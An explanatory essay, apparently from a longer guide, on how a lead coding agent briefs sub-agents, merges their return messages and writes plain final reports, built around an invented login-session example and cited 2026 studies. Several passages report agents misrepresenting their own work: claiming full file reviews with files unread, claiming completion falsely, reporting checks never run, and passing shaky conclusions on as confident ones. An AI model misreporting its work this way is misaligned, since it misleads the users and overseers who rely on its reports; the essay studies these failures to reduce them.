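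The *purpose* helps the sub-agent make choices the lead agent didn't foresee. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that the model tends to perform better when it has the reason for a request, and suggests stating the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do.

The lead agent should quote constraints in the user's words, because paraphrasing loses details. For example, "Must keep their 30-day sessions" can become "keep mobile sessions long". Quoting also separates what the user asked for from what the lead agent assumed. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions by searching the web, found that models sometimes add unsupported information to the queries they delegate.

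Quoting the user adds little to the brief's length, since users write far less than agents read. A lead agent could copy every requirement the user has stated instead of guessing which ones matter, as long as it marks any that the user has since withdrawn.

*Interfaces*, the names and formats through which pieces of code exchange data, need to be copied exactly, as the lost `file_data` field shows. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a lead agent in Kimi Code, another coding assistant, that did this well. It had to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences, and divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents. Each sub-agent received the relevant source files, the shared interface and an instruction to compare its results with those of the original program.

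The job still failed because the lead agent assumed that sub-agents could run for two hours, when the whole task had a limit of 40 minutes. The lead agent waited for all 20 to finish, but 18 were still running at the deadline. The combined program passed 92 of 440 tests. A brief for a timed job should therefore include a deadline that leaves the lead agent time to combine and test the parts.

The brief should include *what is already known or ruled out*, so that the sub-agent doesn't repeat searches or retry an approach that has already failed. It should also list what nobody has checked, so that the sub-agent doesn't mistake a partial search for a complete one.

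The *return instructions* should ask for facts that the lead agent can compare with the user's requirements. A sub-agent told to "report what you changed" is likely to list the functions it edited. If the lead agent asks how long a session now lasts on each kind of device, the answer will show whether the length is wrong on phones.

Finally, the brief should set out *when to stop and ask*. Anthropic's guide suggests pausing for destructive or irreversible actions, a real change of scope, or information that only the user can provide. An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent can't question the user, so it has to end its work and return the question to the lead agent, which can then ask the user and resume the sub-agent with the answer. Such instructions don't always work. In *Lost in Delegation*, telling sub-agents to report failed retrievals was one of several remedies that brought only limited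 gains.

A repaired brief for B, also constructed, could look like this:

> The user wants to change how long people stay logged in without editing the code. Replace the fixed 30-day session length with a value from the settings file, and name the new setting `SESSION_LENGTH_DAYS`. The user's request was "Make the length of a login session configurable." Earlier, they said "People on mobile phones must keep their 30-day sessions." Other code calls `create_session(user_id, device_type)`, where `device_type` is `"mobile"` or `"web"`, so keep its name and arguments. `auth/session.py` sets the session length at login, and `mobile/renew.py` sets it again when the mobile app renews a session. Nobody has searched the admin tools. A separate setting for each user is ruled out because it would need a database change. Edit only `auth/session.py`, `mobile/renew.py` and the settings file, and do not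 edit tests. When you finish, report the functions you changed, how long a session lasts on a phone and on the web when the setting is 7, and every decision you made that this brief does not settle. Stop and return a question if your change would log out people who are already logged in, or if you need to edit another file.

The second quotation gives B the rule it lacked. The return instructions provide a second chance to catch the error, because if B misreads the rule, it will have to report that a phone session lasts 7 days. All this adds a few hundred tokens to a subtask that uses 85,000 (an invented figure).

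To write the brief, the lead agent also has to make many of the decisions that made B's subtask risky to delegate. If the agent can't specify the interface or the limits, it doesn't yet understand the edit well enough to delegate it.

### When a brief contains too much

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts unneeded information in a brief as an error, as well as omissions, so a lead agent cannot succeed by copying everything it has into every brief. Each of the 110 scenarios presents a model with several sub-agent roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model must give each role every piece it needs and nothing else, first by listing the pieces for each role and separately by writing the actual briefs. One piece in each scenario is a decoy, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the model write the briefs but is no use to the sub-agents.

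The average pass rate across 33 models was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%. Models averaged about 2.2 unnecessary disclosures per scenario, counting each piece of information once for every role that received it without needing it. Opus 4.8 did poorly despite its strong coding performance, so being good at writing code doesn't guarantee being good at briefing others.

These figures don't measure how often real briefs cause failures, because one misplaced piece fails the whole scenario and the researchers scored the text without running any sub-agents. Their pass mark also penalises omissions and unnecessary inclusions equally. In coding work, an unneeded sentence usually uses a few tokens and a little attention, while a missing requirement can make the whole change wrong. A lead agent that is unsure whether a constraint is needed should therefore include it.

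A sub-agent needs the facts and requirements it can't find for itself, but it can usually plan its own steps, so the brief doesn't need detailed orders about how to do the work. Anthropic warns that reusable instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output.

### Alternatives to a longer brief

A fork already has the user's remark, but it also carries the rest of the conversation and rereads it at every step. It runs on the same model as the conversation it copies, so the lead agent can't use a fork to assign a simple edit to a cheaper model. If Claude Code has already compacted the conversation, the fork inherits a summary that may no longer include the remark. In practice, Cognition's advice to share full traces works only if the trace is intact and fits in the context window.

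A *shared specification file* lets several agents read exactly the same text. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their coding sub-agent the interface in a file, as they already do when they run models in Claude Code and Codex. In those two assistants, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never failed to read an attachment. That result supports the plan, but it doesn't show whether a file helps when one agent hands work to another, because the agent that read the file also wrote the code.

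Someone has to write the file and keep it up to date. If the lead agent leaves out a requirement or fails to update the file after the user changes their mind, every sub-agent works from the same mistake. Each brief also has to include the file's location and an instruction to read it. A team can put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, but a requirement that matters for only one job would clutter every later session if it were put there.

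The lead agent can also keep one sub-agent for several related subtasks. Anthropic recommends such *long-lived sub-agents* because they keep what they have read, which saves time and money. If the lead agent notices the mistake about phones, it can resume B with a one-sentence correction. This makes an omission easier to fix but doesn't prevent it, because B still receives only what the lead agent sends. A long-lived sub-agent's context window also fills up, and Claude Code then compacts it, which can make the constraints in the original brief less precise.

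*CodeDelegator* (2026) describes the opposite approach. After a failure, the lead agent works out whether a better specification would help. If so, it rewrites the specification and starts a fresh sub-agent. If not, it divides or reformulates the subtask. The new sub-agent doesn't inherit wrong assumptions from the failed attempt, but it has to read the files again. The process also depends on detecting the failure. With the faulty brief, B's edit would pass because the criteria don't cover phones.

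In the constructed example, a specification file works best if the lead agent delegates more than the edit. B needs the 30-day rule to write the code, C needs it to choose which tests to run, and a reviewer needs it to judge the result. The lead agent can quote the user once in the file and put the file's location in all three briefs. The user can also open the file, and may notice a missing requirement before B starts work.

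## Combining the sub-agents' answers

Even with a good brief, a sub-agent reporting to the lead agent has to guess which findings will matter. The lead agent can't tell what the sub-agent left out or how well it checked what it reported.

The table shows the four failures that can follow, using the invented login-session job, where the user wants a configurable session length but people on mobile phones must keep their 30-day sessions.

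| Failure | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| A fact never returned | Sub-agent A reads `mobile/renew.py`, which sets the session length again at each renewal, but lists only `auth/session.py` in its map of the code. |
| A caveat dropped in merging | Sub-agent C returns "214 passed, 12 skipped, no database", and the lead agent keeps "tests pass". |
| A contradiction smoothed over | Sub-agent B reports that phone sessions last 30 days. A reviewer reports that renewal follows the new setting. The lead agent notes that "mobile sessions are handled". |
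| A wrong answer accepted on trust | B reports that it checked the renewal code, which it never opened, and the lead agent doesn't look either. |

The lead agent can recover C's caveat by rereading the message, which is still in its context window. The file that A left out is harder to recover because nothing in that window points to it.

### Facts that never come back

A sub-agent will return a fact only if it identifies it as important. Researchers study this problem with *hidden-profile* tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985 to study human groups, according to *Consilience* (2026). Every member of the group knows the same set of facts favouring the wrong choice, while the facts that favour the right choice are scattered among the members. People mostly discuss what they all know, and a 2012 meta-analysis found that these groups were significantly less likely to reach the right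 answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups running Claude Mythos 5, and 17 to 36% of the time in groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every episode.

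The models could therefore work out the answer, but most groups failed to pool their information. All the groups except those running Mythos 5 did worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favoured the wrong answer. Models other than Claude also have this problem. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) cites results from HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, where groups drawn from 15 models scored 30.1% and a single agent with all the information scored 80.7%.

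A lead agent with sub-agents has some advantages over these groups. Its sub-agents don't debate or vote, so none of them can give way to an emerging consensus, and the lead agent alone makes the decision after receiving every return message. Anthropic says the difficulty arises mainly when agents have to treat one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a lead agent goes wrong.

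But a sub-agent still has to notice when something only it knows is decisive, and this is harder for it than for the agents in the experiment. They all knew what the group was deciding, whereas A knows only that it must map the code that handles sessions. The lead agent can also repeat the group's mistake by itself. If three return messages mention the login file and one mentions the renewal file, it may treat the renewal file as a minor detail.

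*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) uses an arrangement closer to delegation. A leader gathers facts from three followers, who can talk only to the leader, and then decides. The paper measures the skill of human leaders, however. The same design with a model as leader would show more directly how much information a lead agent loses.

### When a conclusion cannot replace the facts

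Short return messages tend to contain conclusions, such as "the edit is complete" or "the tests pass". Chu and Shen examined when a conclusion is enough. They distinguish three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** the form of the message can carry what the decision needs.
- **Selection:** the sender picks out the relevant facts.
- **Utilisation:** the reader uses those facts correctly.

Their example of insufficiency involves two equally likely types of connector. One agent knows which type a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If each agent reports only how likely it thinks a match is, both correctly answer 50% whichever type they have seen, so combining their reports doesn't help determine whether the connectors match. If the agents share the connector types instead, they can determine this with certainty.

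Chu and Shen calculate the loss as a difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

*Loss* = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*)

*Y* is the right answer, *S* is what every agent knows, *P* is the set of reported probabilities and *U* is the set of private facts. *H* is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once the reader knows the items after the bar. With the connectors, the probabilities leave one bit of uncertainty, as much as an unseen coin toss, and the facts leave none. The loss is therefore one bit, and better judgement by the agents cannot reduce it.

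They then tested language models on a harder version, in which an order and a product had to match in connector, capacity and temperature rating. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a final reader gave the right answer in all 60. All three models had these scores. Two of them had reported every probability exactly, so the 16 errors with each came from the format of the messages.

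The agents' conclusions alone can be enough when each agent's evidence bears on the question independently. In another task, three agents each had a separate, imperfect sensor reading from the same machine, and all three had seen the same inspection result. Their probabilities were enough after a correction to count the inspection result only once.

In coding work, a problem often becomes visible only when facts held by different sub-agents are combined. Suppose sub-agent B edits the session-renewal code and knows that it looks up each session in a database, while sub-agent C knows that no database was running during the tests. Neither fact looks like a problem on its own, so B returns "edit complete" and C returns "tests pass". The lead agent can't tell from those two reports that the renewal code hasn't been tested.

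It is difficult for an agent to choose what to send when it doesn't know the question. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent held a manual of error codes and another knew which code to look up. Their messages could total only 64 tokens. When the manual holder had to send entries without knowing the code, a fixed rule that sent as many as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100. When the other agent sent the code first, both Qwen models (open models from Alibaba) got all 100 right.

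Results were worse when a model chose the entries. The larger Qwen model sent about five entries on average, although seven would have fitted, and scored 69. In another task, the first sender had three relevant facts that would have fitted within its token limit, but the instructions advised it to include at most two, and it usually left out the temperature requirement. A lead agent that asks for "a brief summary" may lose details in the same way, even when there is room for them.

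If the lead agent has a question when it delegates, it should put it in the brief. If the question comes up later, it can resume the sub-agent and ask. In the experiment, asking first shortened the messages but increased total processing. The larger Qwen model processed 12,203 tokens per case when it asked first and 4,680 when it didn't. A model may also fail to ask. A small Gemma model, from Google, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and gained nothing from the extra step.

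In one experiment, a reader received all 1,024 entries of a manual in a compact code and answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. With eight times the allowance for reasoning, it answered all 25. A lead agent may likewise misread a dense return message even when it receives every detail.

Missing information also led to confident guesses. When the smaller Qwen model's final reader never received the code, it sometimes guessed instead of saying so. These guesses accounted for all 18 of the model's errors in the tasks where agents spoke in turn, and the reader stated 17 of them with complete certainty.

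These were small models working on artificial puzzles with tight limits, so the error rates don't carry over to Claude Code or Codex. The result about sufficiency applies to any model, because a lead agent can't recover a distinction that the return messages don't contain.

### The lost test caveat

In the constructed example, C runs the project's 226 tests after the edit. Twelve of them need a database. None is running, so the test program skips those 12 and records the reason for each. The information then shrinks in two steps:

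| Text | Contents | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Test output, in C's context window | The name of every test and the reason for each skip | No test of session renewal on phones ran |
| C's return message | "214 passed, 12 skipped, no database" | Twelve tests did not run, and why, but not which ones |
| The lead agent's summary | "Tests pass" | Nothing about the skipped tests |

The roughly 5% of tests that were skipped are the ones most likely to reveal that phone sessions have become shorter, because they use a database to store a session and later renew it. The summary still seems fair, since no test failed and about 95% passed. A script that checks only for failures would also report success with many test programs, because they don't treat a skipped test as a failure.

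Both agents contributed to the loss. C gave the number of tests that did not run but not their names, perhaps because it hadn't been told that phones mattered. The lead agent had that information, but it left out the number, which should have prompted it to ask for the names. It could have written "214 tests passed; 12 did not run because there was no database" and then resumed C to ask which 12. C still has the test output, so it could answer with little work.

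A lead agent can easily drop a caveat when it merges sub-agents' answers, because merging usually means writing another summary. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) is a survey of methods for training teams of agents. Zhang found two methods that address how a lead agent should combine partial results. Both rely on a language model's summary, which Zhang calls "lossy and uncalibrated". *Uncalibrated* means that the confidence of the wording doesn't match how likely the claim is to be true. None of the 84 works Zhang collected up to 4 May 2026 combined results by explicitly modelling how uncertain each sub-agent's claims were.

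That is a judgement about two research methods rather than a measurement of commercial coding assistants. *Context Cartography* (2026) describes a similar gap in a system whose sub-agents return condensed results. These sit side by side in the lead agent's context window, and no separate mechanism merges them or removes duplicates. Whether a caveat survives then depends on how the lead agent words its next message.

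*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *confidence laundering* for cases where an agent makes a shaky decision and passes it on in a tidy form that the next agent trusts too much. An agent may write exactly the same sentence whether it barely preferred an option or was sure of it. The receiving agent can check the result for signs of weakness, but it can't recover how uncertain the sender was. In the paper's tests, passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every receiving model tried.

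Summaries can also make uncertain claims sound certain. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examines software that condenses an agent's notes into stored "facts". In one case, the software rewrote a casual, hedged remark about a person's access rights as a firm, dated statement, and an agent relied on it to grant access the person should not have had. Although the paper covers long-term memory rather than the merging of return messages, in both cases a model shortens text whose hedges matter.

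The risk of error grows each time one agent passes information to another. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) examined a chain in which one agent interviewed a person, another extracted the content and a third answered questions about it. Each transfer lost or distorted something, and the last agent presented facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence. When sub-agents start their own sub-agents, a caveat can be lost at any of several transfers before it reaches the user.

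### Contradictions between sub-agents

Two conflicting return messages are useful evidence that at least one of them is wrong or out of date. A lead agent loses that evidence if it writes a sentence vague enough to cover both. For example, "Mobile sessions are handled" fits both B's report that phone sessions last 30 days and the reviewer's report that renewal follows the new setting.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on such conflicts. In each of 600 tasks, an agent worked in a simulated computer system where other agents had made false, outdated or incompatible claims. For example, a sub-agent relying on old data might report a successful deployment and recommend sending customers to it, while live monitoring showed failing health checks. The agent had to find the truth, correct the system and complete any hand-over.

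Weaker models tended to follow the misleading text, while stronger ones inspected screenshots and dashboards to find out what was true. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 28.7% of the tasks and passed about two thirds of the individual checks. The completion rate understates how often it handled the conflict, because a task counted only if every required step succeeded, including routine ones such as releasing a locked file.

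The models passed 28.1% of tasks that only required investigating a contradiction, and 11.0% of tasks with comparable contradictions that also required a repair. The difference, measured across 20 families of scenarios, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A coding assistant's lead agent has a harder job in one respect, because it has to notice conflicts itself, perhaps between two messages that arrive many steps apart. Lai and colleagues told each agent in advance that the claims conflicted. The lead agent can notice a conflict only if both messages are specific. For example, it could see that "Renewal in `mobile/renew.py` uses `SESSION_LENGTH_DAYS`" conflicts with "phone sessions stay at 30 days", but not if the first message said only "renewal updated".

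The lead agent also shouldn't settle the matter by siding with the majority, because three sub-agents that read the same outdated document will all agree. It can open `mobile/renew.py` with one tool call, and the code there is better evidence than the number of sub-agents that agree.

### Wrong answers accepted on trust

If nothing contradicts a wrong return message, the lead agent has to decide how far to trust it. Anthropic's August study tested a version of this problem. A *listener* agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts. Their reports overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

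The overlap made it possible to identify the lying scout, since a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. The researchers compared each model with two simple policies, one that trusted every report equally and one that ignored a scout as soon as its reports had contradicted those of two others. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the scout lied more often in the routing task, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

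A lead agent is in a similar position, since it depends on reports about work it hasn't seen and gets no warning when one is wrong. But a sub-agent's errors are usually unintentional, and they may come from several sub-agents rather than one that the lead agent could learn to distrust. Sub-agents with separate subtasks also seldom report on the same thing, so an error by B may never contradict anything from A or C. In those respects the lead agent has less to go on than the listener. But it has the great advantage of being able to check the reports, because it has access to the files and the test command.

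Anthropic points out that making a model more sceptical in general would not fix the failures in both of its tests. Groups failed the hidden-profile test partly because they gave too little weight to a lone agent with new evidence, while the listener in the scout test failed by believing a bad source. A lead agent can partly avoid this dilemma by asking for evidence it can inspect. If B gives a file and line number for its claim about renewal, the lead agent can check the claim without having to estimate how trustworthy B is.

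Agents often misreport their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents asked to review sets of files left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. A lead agent that delegated the review and relied on such a report would repeat the error in its own answer.

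Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but a lead agent with little time should probably check claims of success first.

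A true statement can also support the wrong conclusion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but its result was for the version deployed before the fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related case in which a controlling program gave several agents the wrong starting version of the code. Each agent could have reported accurately on its own copy and still misled whoever combined the results. A return message about a test or deployment should therefore identify the version it applies to.

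### Fixed return fields

The lead agent can prevent some of these losses by specifying what sub-agents must report. In a simple example from UT Austin course slides, a sub-agent looking for a bug returns the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. *CAIRN* (2026), a system for exploring a problem with several agents, instructs each worker to report the conditions it tested, negative results, the location of any artefacts and what remains uncertain.

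Software can enforce such a form. LangChain lets a developer define a *schema*, a list of named fields and the type of data each must hold, and the sub-agent's completed form then replaces its usual last message. Anthropic's *Get structured output from agents* describes a similar check, in which the software prompts the agent again if its answer doesn't fit the schema. A field for skipped steps or doubts should be compulsory, because an agent may leave out an optional field when it has nothing to report, and the lead agent then can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the agent failed to mention it.

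With such a form, C's return message in the constructed example might read:

| Field | C's entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Commit `4f2a9c1`, which includes B's edit |
| Result | 214 passed, 0 failed, 12 skipped |
| Skipped, and why | The 12 tests of stored sessions, including renewal on phones; no database was running |
| Not established | Whether a phone session still lasts 30 days after renewal |
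| Doubts | None about the tests that ran |
| Full output | `notes/test-output.txt` |

C can fill in "Not established" properly only if its brief or a shared specification includes the 30-day rule.

The software checks only the form of the answer, so a sub-agent that skipped a step can still write "none" under "Skipped" and pass the check. The format may even make the problem worse because, as Shi and colleagues warn, a structured field looks as if somebody has validated it.

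A field for a confidence score doesn't help much either, because the lead agent can't tell from "80% confident" what the other possibility is or how to rule it out. *LProp* (2026) makes this point and adds that full descriptions of uncertainty take more tokens to read. A reasonable compromise is to ask for the most likely way the answer could be wrong. For C, that would be "renewal may fail, because its tests didn't run".

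The form also needs enough room. *Hermes* (2026) trains models to delegate reasoning problems and limits an agent combining its sub-agents' results to two concise lines and a final answer. That may suit a problem with a single correct answer, but in coding work it would leave little room for a list of skipped tests.

A form for sub-agents also doesn't control what the lead agent does with it. Even if C fills in every field correctly, the lead agent can still write "tests pass". *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) addresses this by giving the merged result a form too. The agent that combines the workers' reports must mark the subtask as resolved or unresolved and cite the evidence. If it runs out of time, it returns the findings it can support and any remaining gaps. A coding assistant's lead agent could follow the same rule by copying every skipped step and doubt word for word into its own notes and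 deleting an entry only once it is resolved.

### Files and shared databases

A sub-agent can save the full test log, list of files or set of changes as an artefact and give its location in the return message. This keeps the lead agent's context window clear and preserves the detail in its original wording. Other sub-agents can use the file as well. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a scouting agent leaves a memo listing useful results from a mathematical library, and the lead agent attaches the memo, without summarising it again, to the brief of the agent that writes the proof.

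Having sub-agents write their answers to files can also avoid delays in delivery. *Your subagent finished — you just could not hear it* (rulestack) describes how a developer started two review agents in Claude Code, heard nothing and released the work without them. Both had finished long before. One had written its verdict only in its own transcript, and the other's message was waiting for the main session to end its turn. The reviews contained two findings that the developer's own check had missed, including a factual error already published. The developer now tells reviewers to write their verdicts to a file. These reviewers were long-running "teammate" agents, which have to send messages explicitly, whereas an ordinary sub-agent that the lead agent waits for returns its answer directly.

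Facts that could change the decision belong in the sub-agent's message itself, because a pointer to a file is useful only if someone opens it. If C returns "tests pass, log in `notes/test-output.txt`", the lead agent has no particular reason to open the log. A saved file can also go out of date. If B edits the code again after C's test run, the log will describe an older version, which is why the form above records the commit.

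Very large teams need a more organised way to share work than a folder of files. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The team had to prove 60 statements and started with 47 lemmas from an earlier proof by Anthropic. The agents shared a Git repository and a Postgres database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. In the earlier project, Claude's first attempts failed because agents lost track of each other's work. A platform that kept a shared record of the statements and their parts solved this problem.

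With a database, a helper can look up information when it needs it. The sender doesn't have to guess what every future reader will want, and the lead agent doesn't have to merge 999 return messages. But Anthropic didn't run the same team without the database, so the result doesn't show how much the database contributed.

The agents in the proof project also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the check would catch a helper's error if it wrongly recorded a statement as proved. Most coding jobs have no equivalent check on a database entry such as "session renewal done". Tests can partly verify such an entry, but only for the behaviour they cover and only if they are run.

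Shared notes can also recreate the hidden-profile problem. Agents that have all read the same early conclusion may repeat it instead of looking for evidence against it. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, deals with this by letting some agents post to a shared board without reading it. Cognition's review agent is similarly independent because it starts with a clean context.

For three sub-agents working on login sessions, a single file would be enough to track open points, without a database. Each sub-agent would add what it skipped, assumed or couldn't confirm. In the constructed example, C would add the 12 skipped tests. That entry would stay in the file until somebody ran the tests with a database, and the lead agent would see it when writing the final report.

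## Invented shorthand in what the user reads

When the sub-agents have finished, the lead agent writes the final report. Suppose that in the constructed example of the login sessions it writes this:

> Path-2 shim landed, TTL drift closed, suite green.

The lead agent understands every word of its report because the meanings are in its context window. The user asked for a configurable session length, went away, and came back to an eight-word report that refers in part to things they have never seen. The report leaves out facts the user needs, and the user can't understand even the facts it includes.

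### Six forms of shorthand

| Form | Constructed example | The same in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Coined label | "Path 2 is in." | "The login code now reads the session length from the settings file." |
| Arrow chain | "renew → old TTL → logout" | "When the app renewed a session, it applied the old length, which logged the user out." |
| Stacked compound | "session-store renewal-test skip" | "The tests of session renewal did not run, because they need the session database." |
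| Bare identifier | "`4f2a9c1` covers it." | "The latest commit, `4f2a9c1`, makes the session length configurable." |
| Reference to unseen reasoning | "Went with the cheaper option." | "I used one setting for everybody, because a setting for each user would need a database change." |
| Correction of an unseen draft | "The length isn't in the database after all." | "The session length is in `auth/session.py`." |

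A *coined label* is a name an agent made up while working and then used without explaining it. Here "Path 2" was the second of two designs in the lead agent's notes. An *arrow chain* leaves out the verbs, so the reader has to guess whether an arrow means "calls", "causes" or "and then". A *stacked compound* puts several nouns in a row without showing how they relate. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) illustrates the ambiguity with the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim". A *bare identifier* is exact, but the user has to open the file or commit to learn why it matters.

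A model may refer to output the user can't see, as well as to unseen reasoning. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns developers whose products hide tool results that the model may run a command to "show" the user the command's output, which never reaches the screen. Anthropic suggests following each hidden result with a note that only the model can see it.

A Claude Code user writing on slhck.info describes how Claude's longer documents can correct drafts the reader never saw. When someone reviews a report and asks for a corrected version, Claude writes it for a person who has read the old one. It marks findings as "Retracted", or titles one to say that the cause was "misstated", when a new reader doesn't know what was stated before. With sub-agents, the unseen draft can be a message that a sub-agent sent back to the lead agent. In the table, sub-agent A had reported that the session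 length was in the database, and the lead agent is correcting that claim for a user who never saw it.

### Telling a coined label from a technical term

An unfamiliar word can be acceptable if the reader can look it up. A programmer who has forgotten "TTL" can find that it stands for "time to live", a standard term for how long a stored item stays valid, but "Path 2" has a meaning only in the transcript.

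On mcp.directory, a website that lists tools for AI assistants, *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* judges a term by whether the writer can expect the reader to know it. Writers can expect programmers to know "idempotent", which describes an operation that gives the same result however often it runs. Many programmers also know "footgun", a feature that makes it easy to damage your own work. But programmers have no reason to expect "clique" to mean an ordinary group.

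The article's best example comes from a Reddit user whose application had a field called `initialVerification`. This was a legitimate term the user had chosen, but Claude started writing "IV" everywhere, a label it had coined. The user wondered whether it meant "intravenous" or the Roman numeral four, and eventually set up automatic checks to reject coined labels from the code.

Ordinary words with a private meaning are harder to catch, because the user may think they understand them. The lead agent can check whether the user could find the intended meaning in a dictionary, in the project's files or in the conversation they took part in. If the user and the lead agent had discussed two designs and called them Path 1 and Path 2, "Path 2" would pass.

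Stock phrases are a separate problem from coined labels. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) discusses Claude's frequent use of "load-bearing", a builder's term, for anything important. The reader can usually tell what the phrase refers to, but Jadhav points out that a metaphor applied to everything doesn't distinguish one thing from another. Complaints about Claude's writing often mix stock phrases with coined labels, but a count of one doesn't measure the other.

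### The complaints of 2026

Jadhav cites one user's count, in which "load-bearing" rose from 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 to 12.0 in Opus 4.7. Someone filed a bug report about the word on 26 April 2026, and users were still complaining about it in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. One person's count is weak evidence for an exact 24-fold increase, but Jadhav thinks the complaints are consistent enough to confirm a jump.

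In June, the post on slhck.info used the name "Claudish", which its author tentatively credits to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. The author distinguishes clichés from something worse, compressed half-sentences with nouns used as adjectives. One example, "fleet-storm collapse", came from an answer Claude gave after the author had changed its general instructions to ask for plainer English.

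The Reddit thread that mcp.directory quotes began on 6 July with a complaint that Claude made up compound words and used them in specifications and plans without defining them. The thread drew more than 700 upvotes and 376 comments in a day. This response shows that many people shared the complaint, but not how often the problem occurs.

Opus 5 drew more complaints in August. *Pairing with AI #2* quotes the model's review of a program that suggests image descriptions. The model compared the suggestions to a meal and the program's acknowledgement to a garnish, then concluded that "garnish shouldn't be able to take the meal down." The author, who was doing the review with Claude, struggled to work out which part had the problem.

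Users disagree about which models are worst. *Pairing with AI #2* exempts Fable and Sonnet, while one Reddit user named Sonnet 5 and Fable as the worst offenders. *Vibe Check* (Parrott and Shipper, 2026) also found the first Fable model hard to understand. These users were doing different work with different instructions, so their impressions don't amount to a ranking.

Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 confirms much of what users describe. It warns that in long conversations with many tool calls, the model can produce arrow chains, excessive technical detail and references to thinking the user never saw. Anthropic supplies an instruction developers can add that allows shorthand between tool calls but tells the model to write its final message for a reader who saw none of the work.

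Under that instruction, the model should open with the outcome, then explain the one or two things it needs from the user as if they were new. It should drop the terms it used while working or explain them again, and describe each file, commit or option in its own plain-language clause. It should put clarity before brevity. Anthropic says this mitigates the problem but gives no figure for the effect.

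Later Fable models seem better. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as using little unexplained jargon, although its sentences sometimes run longer than Fable 5's, with fewer paragraph breaks. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones in the same families. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, repeats this under the heading "The Official Pitch", a fair label for a company's summary of its testers' impressions. Anthropic apparently doesn't consider the problem solved, since its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still has a section called "Make reports easy to follow", meant for products whose users read final reports or hand-offs after long tasks.

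### Other companies' models

The Reddit user who started the July thread wanted Claude to write as plainly as Codex seemed to. But Clark and colleagues found related habits in models from different companies. They studied nine recent models: four from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model chatted, wrote essays and did five coding sessions, in which it copied a real project, looked for bugs and fixed them.

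The researchers counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. They compared the model's writing with roughly similar human writing, such as posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites for the coding sessions. They also compared each sentence with a version translated into Japanese and back, which tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. If a feature was rarer after translation, the model had probably used it in place of a more ordinary way of saying the same thing.

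All nine models used rare word combinations more often than the human writers did. They also more often attached verbs meant for living things to lifeless subjects, such as a function that "swallows" an error. Most of the nine stacked more nouns in conversation. In one of the researchers' examples of a rare combination, from a coding session, Opus 5 wrote that tests were "verified red", presumably meaning it had confirmed that they failed on the old code. It used the phrase four times in one conversation.

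This is the best evidence that the problem extends beyond Claude, but it is indirect. The researchers measured the text and didn't test whether people understood it. They also didn't count coined labels separately. "Path-2 shim" would register as a rare combination, but so would an apt new phrase that the model had properly explained.

### Where the shorthand comes from

One explanation is that an agent abbreviates between tool calls, when nobody else needs to understand it, and continues to do so in the final message. Anthropic's instruction assumes something like this. The author on slhck.info also noticed more compressed half-sentences after long reasoning or many tool calls. But they often saw them in Claude's first reply to a prompt too, when Claude had less working shorthand to carry over.

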